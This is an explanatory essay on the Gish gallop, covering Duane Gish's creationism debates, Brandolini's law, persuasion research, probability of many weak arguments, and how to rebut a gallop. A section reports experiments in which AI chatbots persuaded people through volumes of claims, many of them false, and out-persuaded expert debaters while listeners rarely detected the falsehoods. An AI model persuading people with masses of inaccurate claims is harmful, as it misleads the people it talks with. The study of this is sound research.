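# The Gish gallop: overwhelming an opponent with many weak arguments

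## What a Gish gallop is, where the name comes from, and why it works

In a Gish gallop, a speaker makes more arguments than an opponent can answer in the time available, with little regard for their quality. Some writers call this proof by verbosity. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott (1994) coined the name in *Debates and the Globetrotters* to describe how Duane Gish debated. Gish was an American biochemist who argued in public for creationism, the belief that God made the basic kinds of plants and animals separately. Scott was then director of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools.

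In a Gish gallop, the speaker raises more points than the opponent can get through. The claims come quickly, though the speaker does not necessarily talk fast. The speaker is also indifferent to the quality of the points, which is easy to confuse with lying. In a remark that NCSE reported in 2023, Scott described the galloper as pouring out information, "accurate or not." A gallop can therefore contain true statements, but the speaker does not much care which ones are true. Some definitions are narrower. The word history *Gish gallop* (2024), on the etymology site Wordorigins, limits the term to falsehoods, misrepresentations and shoddy arguments, and calls a torrent of accurate and relevant points "squid ink."

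The last part is a format that limits the reply, since without a time limit a patient opponent could answer the arguments one by one. Scott's 1994 essay uses the name for the format as much as for Gish himself, referring to "the 'Gish Gallop' format of most debates." In *Confronting Creationism*, Scott (2004) again applied it to loose formats that let a speaker present "misconception after misconception," and said she had named it in honor of "its most avid practitioner."

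### The Institute for Creation Research and its debates

After the US Supreme Court ruled in 1968 that states could not ban the teaching of evolution, creationists began asking schools to teach "creation science" alongside evolution. The Institute for Creation Research (ICR), a Christian organization in San Diego, argued for this at universities. Henry Morris was its president, and Gish, who had a doctorate in biochemistry from Berkeley, was its vice president and chief debater.

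Hart (2016) recounts in *Mapping the Creation-Evolution Debate in Public Life* that the first debate was unplanned. Gish had just given a two-day seminar in 1971 when a professor invited him to speak to a class. He found a full auditorium of nearly 800 seats, and afterwards he argued with the biologist G. Ledyard Stebbins and several colleagues for more than two hours. The first organized debate followed in October 1972 at the University of Missouri in Kansas City, between Morris and the geologist Robert Gentile, who had apparently not prepared. Even the campus newspaper wrote favorably of Morris. Creationists and scientists held more than 300 such debates over the 1970s and 1980s.

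Morris doubted at first that the debates were worth the trouble, but he changed his mind when he saw that they drew larger audiences, and more people who were neither Christians nor creationists, than anything else the institute did. He came to call them "a tremendous open door for the spread of creationism." At Auburn University in 1988, Gish told the audience that the leading journals would reject any article favorable to creation, which he called censorship. He asked students to hear the scientific evidence on both sides and decide for themselves.

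That account deserves some weight because evolution draws on astronomy, chemistry, geology and biology, as Scott stresses, so an honest critic could easily have many things to say. The length of Gish's case therefore proves little against him, but his handling of sources is more serious evidence. According to Hart, Gish reported in his book *Evolution? The Fossils Say No!* that the anatomist Charles Oxnard held that australopithecines, early relatives of humans, moved much as orangutans do. Oxnard had written that the orangutan is "not the model for these creatures." Hart openly supports teaching evolution, but he found several misquotations, which anyone can check against the originals.

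The wording of the motions also helped Gish. In many of the early debates, the motion was only about evolution, so the creationist could attack without having to defend anything, and losing one point did him little harm. In 1982 the biologist Karl Fezer proposed that he and Morris debate the ICR's own claim that the creation model is at least as scientific as the evolution model. Morris refused. Hart considers such one-sided motions essential to the gallop.

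### Gish against Doolittle, 1981

The biggest of the early debates took place on October 13, 1981, at Liberty Baptist College in Lynchburg, Virginia. Russell Doolittle, a biochemist at the University of California, San Diego, faced Gish before about 5,000 people. The television preacher Jerry Falwell moderated, and his program, the *Old-Time Gospel Hour*, broadcast a recording nationally the following spring. Each man had 18 minutes to open, 5 minutes for rebuttal and 2 minutes to sum up, and Doolittle went first after a coin toss.

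He lost badly, by his own account and everyone else's. "I am devastated," he told the *Washington Post*, which ran the headline "Science Loses One to Creationism" on its front page. Creationists distributed the videotape until 1993.

The gallop can account only for what happened after Gish spoke, when Doolittle had five minutes to answer him. Doolittle had already run into trouble in his opening, before Gish said a word. By Hart's reckoning, he spent nearly nine minutes of it reading aloud from creationist books and filmstrips that a teacher had used in a public school in Livermore, California. He then reached the age of the earth, ran out of time, and flashed through the rest of his slides in about 30 seconds. Gish later complained, correctly, that the Livermore material had nothing to do with the scientific evidence. Gish also had a friendly audience and a script that, in Doolittle's words,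 he had "memorized perfectly."

### Why a short reply fails

Scott illustrates the difficulty with the example of a creationist who says that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, has admitted that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. Gould did say something similar, but about the rate of evolutionary change. The claim takes a few seconds to make, but to correct it the opponent has to explain what Gould meant, distinguish how fast evolution goes from whether it happened, and explain why a scientist's fame does not settle the matter. The audience may also need some basic biology to follow the explanation.

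Unanswered points also leave listeners with doubts, which Scott calls the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. A listener accepts that the creationist was wrong about intermediate fossils and radiometric dating, but wonders why the scientist said nothing about polonium halos (tiny rings of discoloration in rock that creationists cite as evidence of a sudden creation). Successfully rebutting other points doesn't remove that doubt, and may even make the silence on the unanswered ones more noticeable.

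Scott wrote from long experience of these events and offers no surveys of audiences before and after. She also gives a second explanation, unrelated to the number of arguments. Churches brought members by the busload to cheer for their champion, much as crowds came to watch the Harlem Globetrotters make fools of a hired opposing team. Her essay cannot show how much of the effect came from the gallop and how much from the crowd. As a remedy, she proposed a series of short exchanges on single topics, which she says the ICR always declined.

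The time problem, at least, is easy to put into numbers. As an illustration, take an 18-minute opening with a new claim every 45 seconds. That makes 24 claims. If each takes two minutes to refute, a full reply needs 48 minutes. An opponent with five minutes can deal with two and a half claims, or about a tenth. In general:

share answered = (reply time ÷ opening time) × (time to make a claim ÷ time to refute it)

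Here that is 5/18 × 45/120, or about 0.10. The first fraction reflects the short rebuttal, and the second reflects the extra time it takes to refute a claim. Even if refuting a claim took no longer than making it, an opponent with five minutes could answer only 28 percent of the claims. With a full 18 minutes, the opponent would get through nine of the 24. With these figures, the short rebuttal limits the reply slightly more than the time needed to refute each claim.

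The real debate was close to the illustration on one side but not on the other. In Hart's transcript of the recording, Gish's opening contains about 26 claims that would each need a separate answer, or one every 42 seconds if he used all his time.

| Subject | Claims in Gish's opening | Claims Doolittle's rebuttal addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Science, religion and schools | 6 | 2 |
| Origin of the universe | 4 | 2 |
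| Chance and the origin of life | 6 | 2 |
| Fossils, including whales | 6 | 0 |
| Human ancestry | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 7 |

This count involves judgment. A reader who merged overlapping claims might stop near 20, and one who split them more finely could pass 30. Gish was not talking especially fast, since his opening runs to roughly 2,200 words, or about 125 a minute. But he moved on quickly from each claim. He gave one sentence to Piltdown Man, a supposed human ancestor that turned out to be a forgery, and one to "Nebraska Man," which turned out to be a pig's tooth. Both statements are accurate, but a reply would have had to explain why neither undermines the rest of the evidence for human evolution.

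Doolittle addressed about a quarter of the claims, more than the illustration predicts, because he spent well under a minute on each. Gish had cited the Second Law of Thermodynamics as proof that an ordered universe could not arise by itself, and Doolittle replied only by quoting a creationist physicist who rejected the argument. Falwell cut Doolittle off during his evidence on human ancestry. Doolittle never reached Gish's quotation from the Cambridge botanist E. J. H. Corner, that "the fossil record of plants is in favor of creation." Corner had written "higher plants," meaning mainly the flowering plants, whose ancestry was then obscure. Omitting "higher" changed the meaning, and an opponent would have needed Corner's text to notice.

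### Brandolini's law

The general complaint about such tactics, that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, is now known as Brandolini's law. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted it on Twitter in January 2013. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, on the difference between quick and deliberate judgment, and had then watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio on a television talk show.

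The Italian blogger Uriel Fanelli had already published a version of this idea in 2010. In 1845, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained that his protectionist opponents "need only a few words to set forth a half-truth," while free traders must answer with "long and arid dissertations" (quoted from Econlib's English text of *Economic Sophisms*). Jonathan Swift's 1710 line that falsehood flies and truth comes limping after it is often quoted in this context too, though Swift was writing about how fast a lie spreads, not the work of refuting it.

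Brandolini's factor of ten is a figure of speech that he didn't base on any measurement. In *Brandolini's Law*, Itamar, who writes the newsletter Effectiviology, calls the law a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and prefers the weaker statement that bullshit *often* takes more energy to refute than to create. The ratio varies widely between cases. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that he said had taken its maker 15 minutes, which is a ratio of nearly a hundred, counting eight-hour days. The gallop in the illustration above works with a ratio of less than three. The cases people remember are also likely to be the ones that took more work to refute, because people mostly bother to refute nonsense that has caught on.

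Refutation can be easy. One good counterexample disproves a universal claim, and a mathematician may need only minutes to find the false step in a long and laborious "proof." It is also easy to refute many claims together when they share a false premise. Much of Gish's argument from probability assumed that proteins of modern size had to come together by chance in a single step. Doolittle replied that the earliest proteins were small and simple, and grew through gene duplication. If he was right, his reply refutes most of Gish's claims about probability, including some Doolittle never mentioned.

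Repetition also makes the arguments easier to rebut. Gish's presentation hardly changed from one debate to the next, so when the biologist Kenneth Saladin debated him at Auburn in 1988, Saladin could draw on eight years of rebuttals in the journal *Creation/Evolution*. But even a brief, correct account of the Second Law of Thermodynamics can be too hard to follow for an audience that has just heard a simpler one.

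### Exhaustion, and the spread of the term

In *Epistemic Exhaustion and the Retention of Power*, the philosopher Mark Satta (2024) considers what happens to people who face tactics like the Gish gallop repeatedly. He defines epistemic exhaustion as mental fatigue from trying to work out, hold on to or communicate one's beliefs under conditions that make this unusually hard. He classes the Gish gallop as a burden-shifting tactic, one that leaves the other person with far more of the work. It shifts the burden through volume, since a speaker can easily rattle off a dozen claims, while answering them point by point may require research. The gap widens if the speaker is also indifferent to the truth, a point for which Satta cites Brandolini's law.

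Satta argues that exhaustion usually comes from encountering bad arguments repeatedly, over long periods and with many people, rather than from any single one. Some exhausted people then rely more on their own political side, because accepting its account takes less effort. Others decide that the truth is out of reach or stop taking part, though some persist. Satta also argues that this fatigue tends to protect whoever already holds power, since reform needs people with the energy to inform and persuade each other. His paper is a philosophical argument with examples but no measurements, so it does not show how common the condition is or how much of it galloping causes. It does suggest why a gallop could succeed without convincing anybody. If an opponent gives up, the claims go unanswered, as they do when an opponent runs out of time. Propaganda spread over many channels, which the research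 organization RAND calls the "firehose of falsehood," raises the same problem on a larger scale.

Opponents of creationism have argued this way too. According to NCSE, the biologist Kenneth Miller used a gallop against Gish himself in Tucson in 1982. When the television educator Bill Nye debated the creationist Ken Ham in 2014, he deliberately piled up examples, believing that Ham would not have time to address many of them. Hart calls this a "reverse Gish Gallop" and judges it less objectionable than the original because Nye did not misquote or distort his evidence.

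The term stayed mostly within the creationism debates until about 2010. In August of that year, as *Gish gallop* records, the physicist Greg Gbur applied it to a page on the website Conservapedia that listed 24 "counterexamples to relativity," all of which he found misleading, incoherent or dishonest. Gbur complained that most readers would be swayed by the quantity of the "evidence" and would not look closely at the details. The constraint was now the reader's patience rather than a debate's time limit. By October 2012 the term had reached electoral politics, when a columnist in the Lowell, Massachusetts, *Sun* applied it to Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and called the tactic a "brilliant creation" for an age of 24-hour news, in which stories come and go before anyone has fully checked them.

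## When many arguments are good evidence and when they are not

Gbur assumed that quantity sways readers. Experiments suggest that he was right about inattentive readers and less right about careful ones. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave people three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, on an issue that did or did not matter to them personally. According to an article from the Rotman School of Management, nine arguments persuaded people with little at stake more than three did, even if the arguments were weak. For people with a lot at stake, nine strong arguments were still more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones were less persuasive than three. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites the result for people with little at stake as support for a rule of thumb that longer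 messages are better, which spares listeners from judging the content.

A gallop of weak arguments should therefore work on a half-attentive audience and backfire on an attentive one. But even an interested audience may not have time to weigh each point in a crowded debate.

Adding irrelevant information can also weaken a case. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley reported this "dilution effect" in 1981. They asked people to predict someone's behavior from useful information, and people made less extreme predictions when they were also given irrelevant facts. Similarly, an employer might give less weight to an applicant's excellent references after also learning the applicant's height.

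Psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces it partly to listeners' habit, in everyday conversation, of assuming that whatever they hear is relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details change how typical a person seems of a group, so the right details can strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the usual view that people are combining the evidence badly. An opponent therefore can't count on a gallop's weak arguments to make it less persuasive.

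*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence from real debates. It analyzes 118 debates staged by Intelligence Squared U.S., in which panels of experts argue before an audience that votes before and after. A statistical model using only features of language and interaction, such as pronouns, hedges and questions, predicted the winner 66.1 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.7 percent when the model also estimated how strong each topic was for each side.

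"Strong" here means persuasive, not necessarily true, and the model learned what counts as strong partly from who won. In a separate check that did not depend on who won, three people who did not know the results judged topics from 20 of the debates. They rated 44.4 percent of the winners' topics as strong, against 30.1 percent of the losers', though they often disagreed with each other. The format also gave debaters a better chance to win on quality than Gish's opponents had, with seven-minute openings followed by a long moderated discussion.

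### Experiments with AI persuaders

The largest experiments on the number of claims use chatbots, because researchers can tell a chatbot how to argue and then count what it asserts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Each model argued for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

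Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. No other strategy did as well, and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. By those figures, telling the model to use facts gave listeners roughly twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

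The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was not significantly more persuasive. Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier rate.

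A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, all of whom had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition. In text chats with members of the public, AI shifted opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the debaters, who by then had received eight hours of coaching.

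Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied.

These results are consistent with the idea that making more claims is more persuasive, but they do not isolate the effect of the number of claims. The limits on the AI also changed the length and speed of its messages. Coaching led the debaters to make 54 percent more claims, but that was fewer than two extra per conversation, and their persuasiveness did not rise significantly. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell whether each claim adds a little, whether a longer list is more likely to include something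 that suits the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Nobody argued the other side, so the experiments did not test how the number of claims affects an opponent.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found less sign that number matters. They had an AI argue people out of conspiracy theories, which lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to be brief, it made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, and belief fell by 13.8 points, but the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. When they told it to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. At the 0.3 points per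 claim in the 2025 study, making 8.5 fewer claims would shrink the effect by about 2.6 points, too little for this experiment to detect reliably. So some evidence clearly persuades better than none, but we can't conclude much from this experiment about whether 26 claims persuade better than 18.

### What ten weak arguments are worth

How much *should* a long list of arguments persuade a listener? Probability theory gives an answer if each argument has a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that would turn up 65 percent of the time if the claim is true, and 50 percent of the time if it is false, has a ratio of 1.3. That is a weak argument. For independent arguments, whose errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply:

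odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ...

Suppose a listener starts out thinking a claim is 20 percent likely, which is odds of 0.25. Ten independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, multiply the odds by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. The new odds are about 3.4, a probability of 78 percent. One argument with a likelihood ratio of 14 would have about the same effect. A listener who dismisses each weak argument because it proves little would stay at 20 percent, which is far too low.

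Now suppose that all ten arguments rest on one source, like ten newspapers repeating the same agency report. The listener has in effect heard one argument, so the probability rises only to about 25 percent. If the ten arguments come from three separate sources, it rises to about 35 percent. Irrelevant points have a ratio of 1, so adding any number of them should make a case neither more nor less convincing.

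### Selection by advocates

The calculation assumes that nobody has selected the evidence the listener sees, but an advocate chooses what to show. If someone tosses a coin many times and reports ten heads, the listener can't judge whether the coin is fair without knowing how many tails there were.

When the arguments come from an advocate, the listener should therefore ask how likely the advocate was to find ten such arguments if the claim were false. On a large subject with a long literature, this may be very likely. If an advocate could find ten arguments 95 percent of the time for a true claim and 90 percent of the time for a false one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and a listener who thought the claim was 20 percent likely to be true should raise that to about 21 percent. If the advocate could find ten for a false claim only 30 percent of the time, the ratio is more than 3, and the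 probability rises to about 44 percent.

This discount applies to the number of arguments. A single argument that would be very hard to find if the claim were false, such as a successful and surprising prediction, keeps most of its weight as evidence even when an advocate presents it. Advocates also have good reason to use their best arguments, so if all ten are weak, the advocate probably had nothing better.

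### Many weak arguments or one strong one

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who had worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for relying on many weak arguments. He used to look for a single strong argument on each important question, but his views kept swinging as new evidence came in. It seemed to him that people whose judgments held up better relied on many weak arguments that supported the same conclusion.

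Sinick's example was the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a student's expected earnings. He gave six arguments, including that graduates in such subjects earn more, that well-paid jobs in finance and software need quantitative skills, and that this is the conventional wisdom. Each argument has an obvious reply, such as that engineering graduates might have earned more whatever they studied. But if each reply has an even chance of succeeding, and the replies are independent, the chance that all six succeed is only about 1.5 percent. Sinick was around 90 percent confident in the claim.

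The 1.5 percent is the chance that none of the arguments survives. That doesn't make the claim 98.5 percent likely, because one surviving weak argument would not establish it.

Critics mostly objected to the assumption that the arguments were independent. Graduates' earnings and pay in finance and software are partly the same fact, and Sinick himself conceded that the conventional wisdom probably comes from the earnings figures. Other cases are harder to spot. A dozen studies may approach a question from different angles and still come from the same four researchers. Someone who reads one persuasive book on nutrition comes away with many arguments for a diet, all chosen by one author. Sinick added the example of an investor who likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues are enthusiastic, the project looks good and impressive people are joining, all of which a bubble could produce.

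Sinick accepted that hidden dependence and selection are serious weaknesses, and recommended using both methods together. As a safeguard, he also suggested working out four to eight things that ought to be true if the claim is right, and only then checking them. This helps with selection because people choose the predictions before finding out whether they hold. It helps less with dependence, because the investor's bubble would have passed the same test.

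In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), co-founder Holden Karnofsky drew a related contrast. Sequence thinking follows one chain of reasoning to its conclusion (A, and B, and C, therefore X). Cluster thinking considers a decision from several perspectives and combines the results, giving little weight to any uncertain perspective, however dramatic its conclusion. His example of a sequence is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which has ten steps that Hanson rated at 50 to 80 percent each. If the steps are independent, the probability that all ten hold is between 0.1 and 11 percent. Hanson thought that was enough to justify signing up. Karnofsky worries that the answer is badly wrong if just one step should have been rated at 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely step.

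Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but he also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which is easier to examine and better at producing new ideas. Cluster thinkers often struggle to explain themselves, and when asked for a reason, they may give one unconvincing consideration out of the many they have weighed. If they listed them all, the list could look very much like a Gish gallop. A critic would also have trouble evaluating it, because the speaker has mostly left unstated how much weight each consideration gets.

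### Disjunctive and conjunctive cases

The effect of refuting one argument depends on how the arguments fit together. In a disjunctive case, any one of several arguments is enough to establish the conclusion. A defendant who was abroad on the night of the crime and could not have opened the safe needs only one of those points. In a conjunctive case, every step must hold, as in the argument for cryonics. Sinick's arguments form a third kind, often called a cumulative case, in which each argument makes the conclusion somewhat more likely.

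The table shows what happens to an example of each when one argument fails completely and the rest are independent of it.

| Kind of case | Example | Before | After one argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | Five arguments, each 30% likely to be sound | 83% | 76% |
| Conjunctive | Five steps, each 90% likely to hold | 59% | 0% |
| Cumulative | Ten arguments with a ratio of 1.3, starting from 20% | 78% | 73% |

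The figures for the disjunctive and conjunctive arguments are the chances that each argument succeeds. If a conjunctive argument fails, its conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

A critic can therefore stop after refuting one step of a conjunctive case, but a disjunctive case may still succeed on its remaining arguments. This is one danger of attacking only the weakest point. Sometimes, though, refuting one argument also weakens others. If an argument fails because the speaker misquoted a source, the listener has reason to doubt the speaker's other quotations, so the arguments were not fully independent.

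People often disagree about which kind of case they are looking at, as in disputes over AI risk. A speaker can exploit this confusion by presenting every argument in a list as decisive and then, when one fails, treating it as a minor piece of evidence among many.

### Competitive debate and "spreading"

Some American debating competitions openly reward the number of arguments a side makes. "Spreading," a blend of "speed" and "reading," means talking extremely fast to make more arguments than the other side can answer. It works because judges can easily score an unanswered argument as a point for whoever made it. Spreading developed in policy debate and dominated the US school circuit in the 1990s. Senator Ted Cruz, a champion debater as a student, has called it "a pernicious disease," and the *Wall Street Journal* compared the sound to a cattle auctioneer.

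Defenders of spreading say that speed lets debaters go deeper than they could if they had to persuade an untrained judge. Spreading is also fairer than a gallop in one respect, since both sides know the rule and can prepare for it, although critics reply that teams with more money can buy more preparation. But winning under that rule doesn't show that an argument was good, because the other team may simply have run out of time to answer it. Organizers who disliked the results changed the incentives. Public forum debate, introduced in the early 2000s, rewards depth to slow speakers down, and a format called Big Questions has required a conversational pace since 2016.

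A rule against fast talking would not have stopped Gish, who spoke at an ordinary pace.

### A test for judges

A judge, moderator or reader who faces a long list of arguments can ask five questions.

1. **Are the arguments independent?** Ten points that share a source, a dataset or an assumption may be worth little more than one.
2. **Does the speaker rank them?** Someone who has weighed the evidence can usually say which points matter most. A cluster thinker may find this hard, but should at least be able to say which ones matter least.
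3. **Does the speaker drop refuted ones?** Repeating a point in the next debate, with no answer to the objection, is a bad sign. One slip in a live exchange is not.
4. **Is there time to reply?** A long list is much less of a problem in a written exchange with no deadline.
5. **Does a spot check hold?** Brandolini's law means that a judge will rarely be able to check everything, but checking a few claims gives an estimate of the rest.

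Suppose a speech contains 24 claims and a judge spot-checks three at random. If 12 of the 24 are false, all three pass about 11 percent of the time. If only 3 are false, all three pass about 66 percent of the time. A clean result is therefore about six times as likely from the speech with fewer false claims.

A single failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it happens about a third of the time even when only 3 of the 24 claims are false. Two or more failures are much stronger evidence, because they occur half the time when 12 claims are false and only about 3 percent of the time when 3 are.

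If the speaker chooses which three claims to check, they are presumably the best ones, so a pass is weak evidence about the other 21, but a failure is more damaging than it would be in a random sample. The judge should also check whether each claim supports the conclusion. Gish's remark about Piltdown Man was accurate but did not support the conclusion.

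## How to answer a Gish gallop in a debate and in public

An opponent has the most influence over a gallop before the debate starts, when they can still decline the invitation or change the terms.

### Whether to accept

Scott turned down every invitation to a formal debate and urged other scientists to do the same. She thought organizers held these events to stir up their supporters, who would then pressure local science teachers. The scientist might lose only some pride, but a teacher might stop covering evolution. When people objected that creationists would call scientists cowards, she replied, "So what?" She thought few people outside the movement would hear the taunt, and that a bad defeat would do more harm.

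Frederick Edwords, who edited the journal *Creation/Evolution* and debated Gish several times, thought it was too late for scientists to refuse to debate creationists. Edwords (1982) argued in *Creation-Evolution Debates* that stopping after so many debates would suggest that the creationists had the better case. If no scientist came, the creationist would speak unopposed. Edwords also believed that many listeners were undecided. The biologist David Milne told him that his first debate audience paid closer attention for three hours than any class had in his 12 years of teaching.

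The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) tested part of this disagreement in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*. In six experiments, a total of 1,773 participants encountered a science denier's arguments about vaccination or climate change, with or without a reply. Leaving the denier unanswered had the worst effect. But even a good reply only reduced the damage, so Schmid and Betsch advise scientists to refuse to take part if that would get the event canceled. Their results favor Edwords when the creationist will speak anyway, and Scott when the organizers can't go ahead without a scientist. However, the participants were not sitting in a hall full of the denier's supporters, which was one of Scott's main worries.

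Before agreeing to debate Morris in Tampa, Florida, in September 1981, Kenneth Miller asked a local scientist about the schools and learned that the county had already ordered them to teach creationism. Since he couldn't make things worse, he accepted. About 1,700 people came. By the time he returned to debate Gish six months later, the school board had put the plan on hold, and only 300 people came. Edwords credits the first debate with some of the change but concedes that a court ruling against a similar law in Arkansas probably mattered more.

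Scott did appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt. By 2004 she had three conditions for a public exchange. The topic should not be whether evolution is legitimate science, the format should help the audience learn, and the setting should be neutral. A neutral setting is hard to arrange. Karen Bartelt debated a creationist in a Unitarian Universalist church in 1998. According to Bartelt (2004), in *Debates*, three-quarters of the audience came from nearby fundamentalist churches, although a scientist might expect a friendly audience in such a setting, and her opponent later sold a heavily edited tape.

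### The motion and the format

Someone who accepts a debate should next settle the wording of the motion, which determines who has to prove what. In 1982 Karl Fezer rejected a motion that evolution was the superior explanation of the scientific evidence, and instead asked Morris to defend the claim that creationism is scientific. Morris said he would not "mix science, religion and philosophy in the debate," and the event never took place.

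According to Hart, Edwords had more success with Gish in 1983. Edwords too rejected a motion about the merits of evolution, and proposed others on the age of the earth, Noah's ark, whether humans lived alongside dinosaurs, and equal time for creationism in schools. Gish turned them all down. They settled on the motion that special creation explains the fossil record better than evolution does.

That wording gave Gish something to prove and narrowed the subject. Of the 26 or so claims in his opening against Doolittle, about 10 concerned fossils or human ancestry, so a motion like this would have ruled out more than half. But a speaker can still gallop through ten claims about fossils, and a motion only helps if the moderator enforces it. The new wording also did not become standard. When Saladin debated Gish in 1988, the motion was again that evolution was superior.

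Scott's proposed format goes further by taking one agreed topic at a time. The creationist speaks for 10 minutes, the scientist replies for 5, and the creationist has 2 minutes to respond. They then swap roles for the next topic.

Restricting the debate to one topic probably matters more than shortening the speeches. At the rates used earlier, a five-minute reply could still cover only about 19 percent of a ten-minute speech. But a speaker who has to stay on the Second Law of Thermodynamics will soon run out of separate points, and one explanation may answer several of them.

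Written debate removes the time limit. Scott recommended it in 2004, citing a 1996 online exchange between Miller and Phillip Johnson, an advocate of "intelligent design." In *Debating Creationists* (2009), the neurologist Steven Novella also prefers writing, because it is easier to stay on one point and cite sources. When he asked a creationist on his blog a specific question about the evidence for common descent, the man replied by asking about the origin of the universe and warning of eternal damnation. The man could still change the subject in writing, but readers could check the exchange and see that he had done so.

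Scott and Bartelt both found creationists reluctant to debate in writing. A long written list can still wear out readers, as Gbur feared the 24 "counterexamples to relativity" would.

### Preparing for known claims

Preparation was worthwhile because Gish repeated his arguments. After Gish's televised win over Doolittle, Miller (1982) published *Answers to the Standard Creationist Arguments*, expecting the same points to come up at school boards and in court. Edwords made slides showing how *Triceratops* evolved, used them against Gish in Ontario, and passed them to Miller and Milne. Other debaters can reuse in minutes a refutation that may have taken days to prepare.

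Craig Nelson, who debated Morris at Purdue University in October 1981, had his biology students critique one of Morris's books beforehand. That let him challenge Morris on the flood and the age of the earth, subjects Morris preferred to avoid. Edwords counts this debate and several others from that season as victories. One of them was his own, so he was not a neutral judge, but the ICR's newsletter did call Miller the most effective opponent Morris had faced.

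Doolittle, however, had prepared too. He began in 1980, had already debated Gish once, and received so much material from supporters that he joked about needing a full-time secretary, but he still ran out of time. A debater with 18 minutes probably gains more from rehearsing with a clock than from collecting extra evidence.

### Replying on stage

The best-known advice for the debate itself comes from the journalist Mehdi Hasan, who set it out in *How to Beat Trump in a Debate* (2023). He recommends three steps:

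1. Pick the weakest claim and demolish it.
2. Refuse to move on until the point is settled.
3. Tell the audience what the speaker is doing, and give the tactic its name.

This solves the time problem by giving up on a complete reply. It can also work very well on an audience. In Miller's second Tampa debate, Gish said that an earlier dinosaur, *Monoclonius*, showed no beginnings of the horns on *Triceratops*. Miller read aloud from a leading textbook that described such "incipient horns," then handed Gish the text and suggested he study it before their next debate. The audience roared with laughter.

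Miller had refuted only one claim about one group of dinosaurs, and Gish's other claims about fossils might still have been right. Refuting the weakest claim also works against good speeches. Suppose one speech has 12 false claims out of 24 and another has only 3. A well-informed opponent who looks for the weakest claim will find a false one in either speech, so the audience learns little from the refutation about which speech they heard. A random spot check is more informative because the opponent doesn't choose which claims to test.

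The weakest claim is a fair target if the rest of the case depends on it, or if the error casts doubt on the speaker's honesty. Gish's shortened quotation from Corner would have been a fair target for the second reason. Otherwise, an opponent who wants to be both fair and effective should attack a claim that matters to the speaker's case.

One way to find such a claim is to ask the speaker, "Which of these is your best argument?" The question is hard to dodge, and if the chosen argument fails, the speaker can't easily dismiss it as a minor point. Milne did something similar in Tucson in 1982. He set up three drawing tablets, with a modern bird's forelimb on the first, a small dinosaur's on the third, and nothing on the second. He then invited Gish to fill the blank tablet with an intermediate form that Gish would accept. The challenge took very little time, and the audience could see that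 neither Gish nor Morris would draw anything. Edwords says an honest drawing of a halfway form would have looked just like the forelimb of *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil that creationists refused to call transitional.

A debater can also group claims that share a false premise and rebut the premise, as Doolittle did with Gish's arguments from probability. Five minutes is enough to rebut two such premises, with a minute left to tell the audience which claims depended on them. This is the only one of these methods that answers many claims at once, but it fails if the claims have nothing in common.

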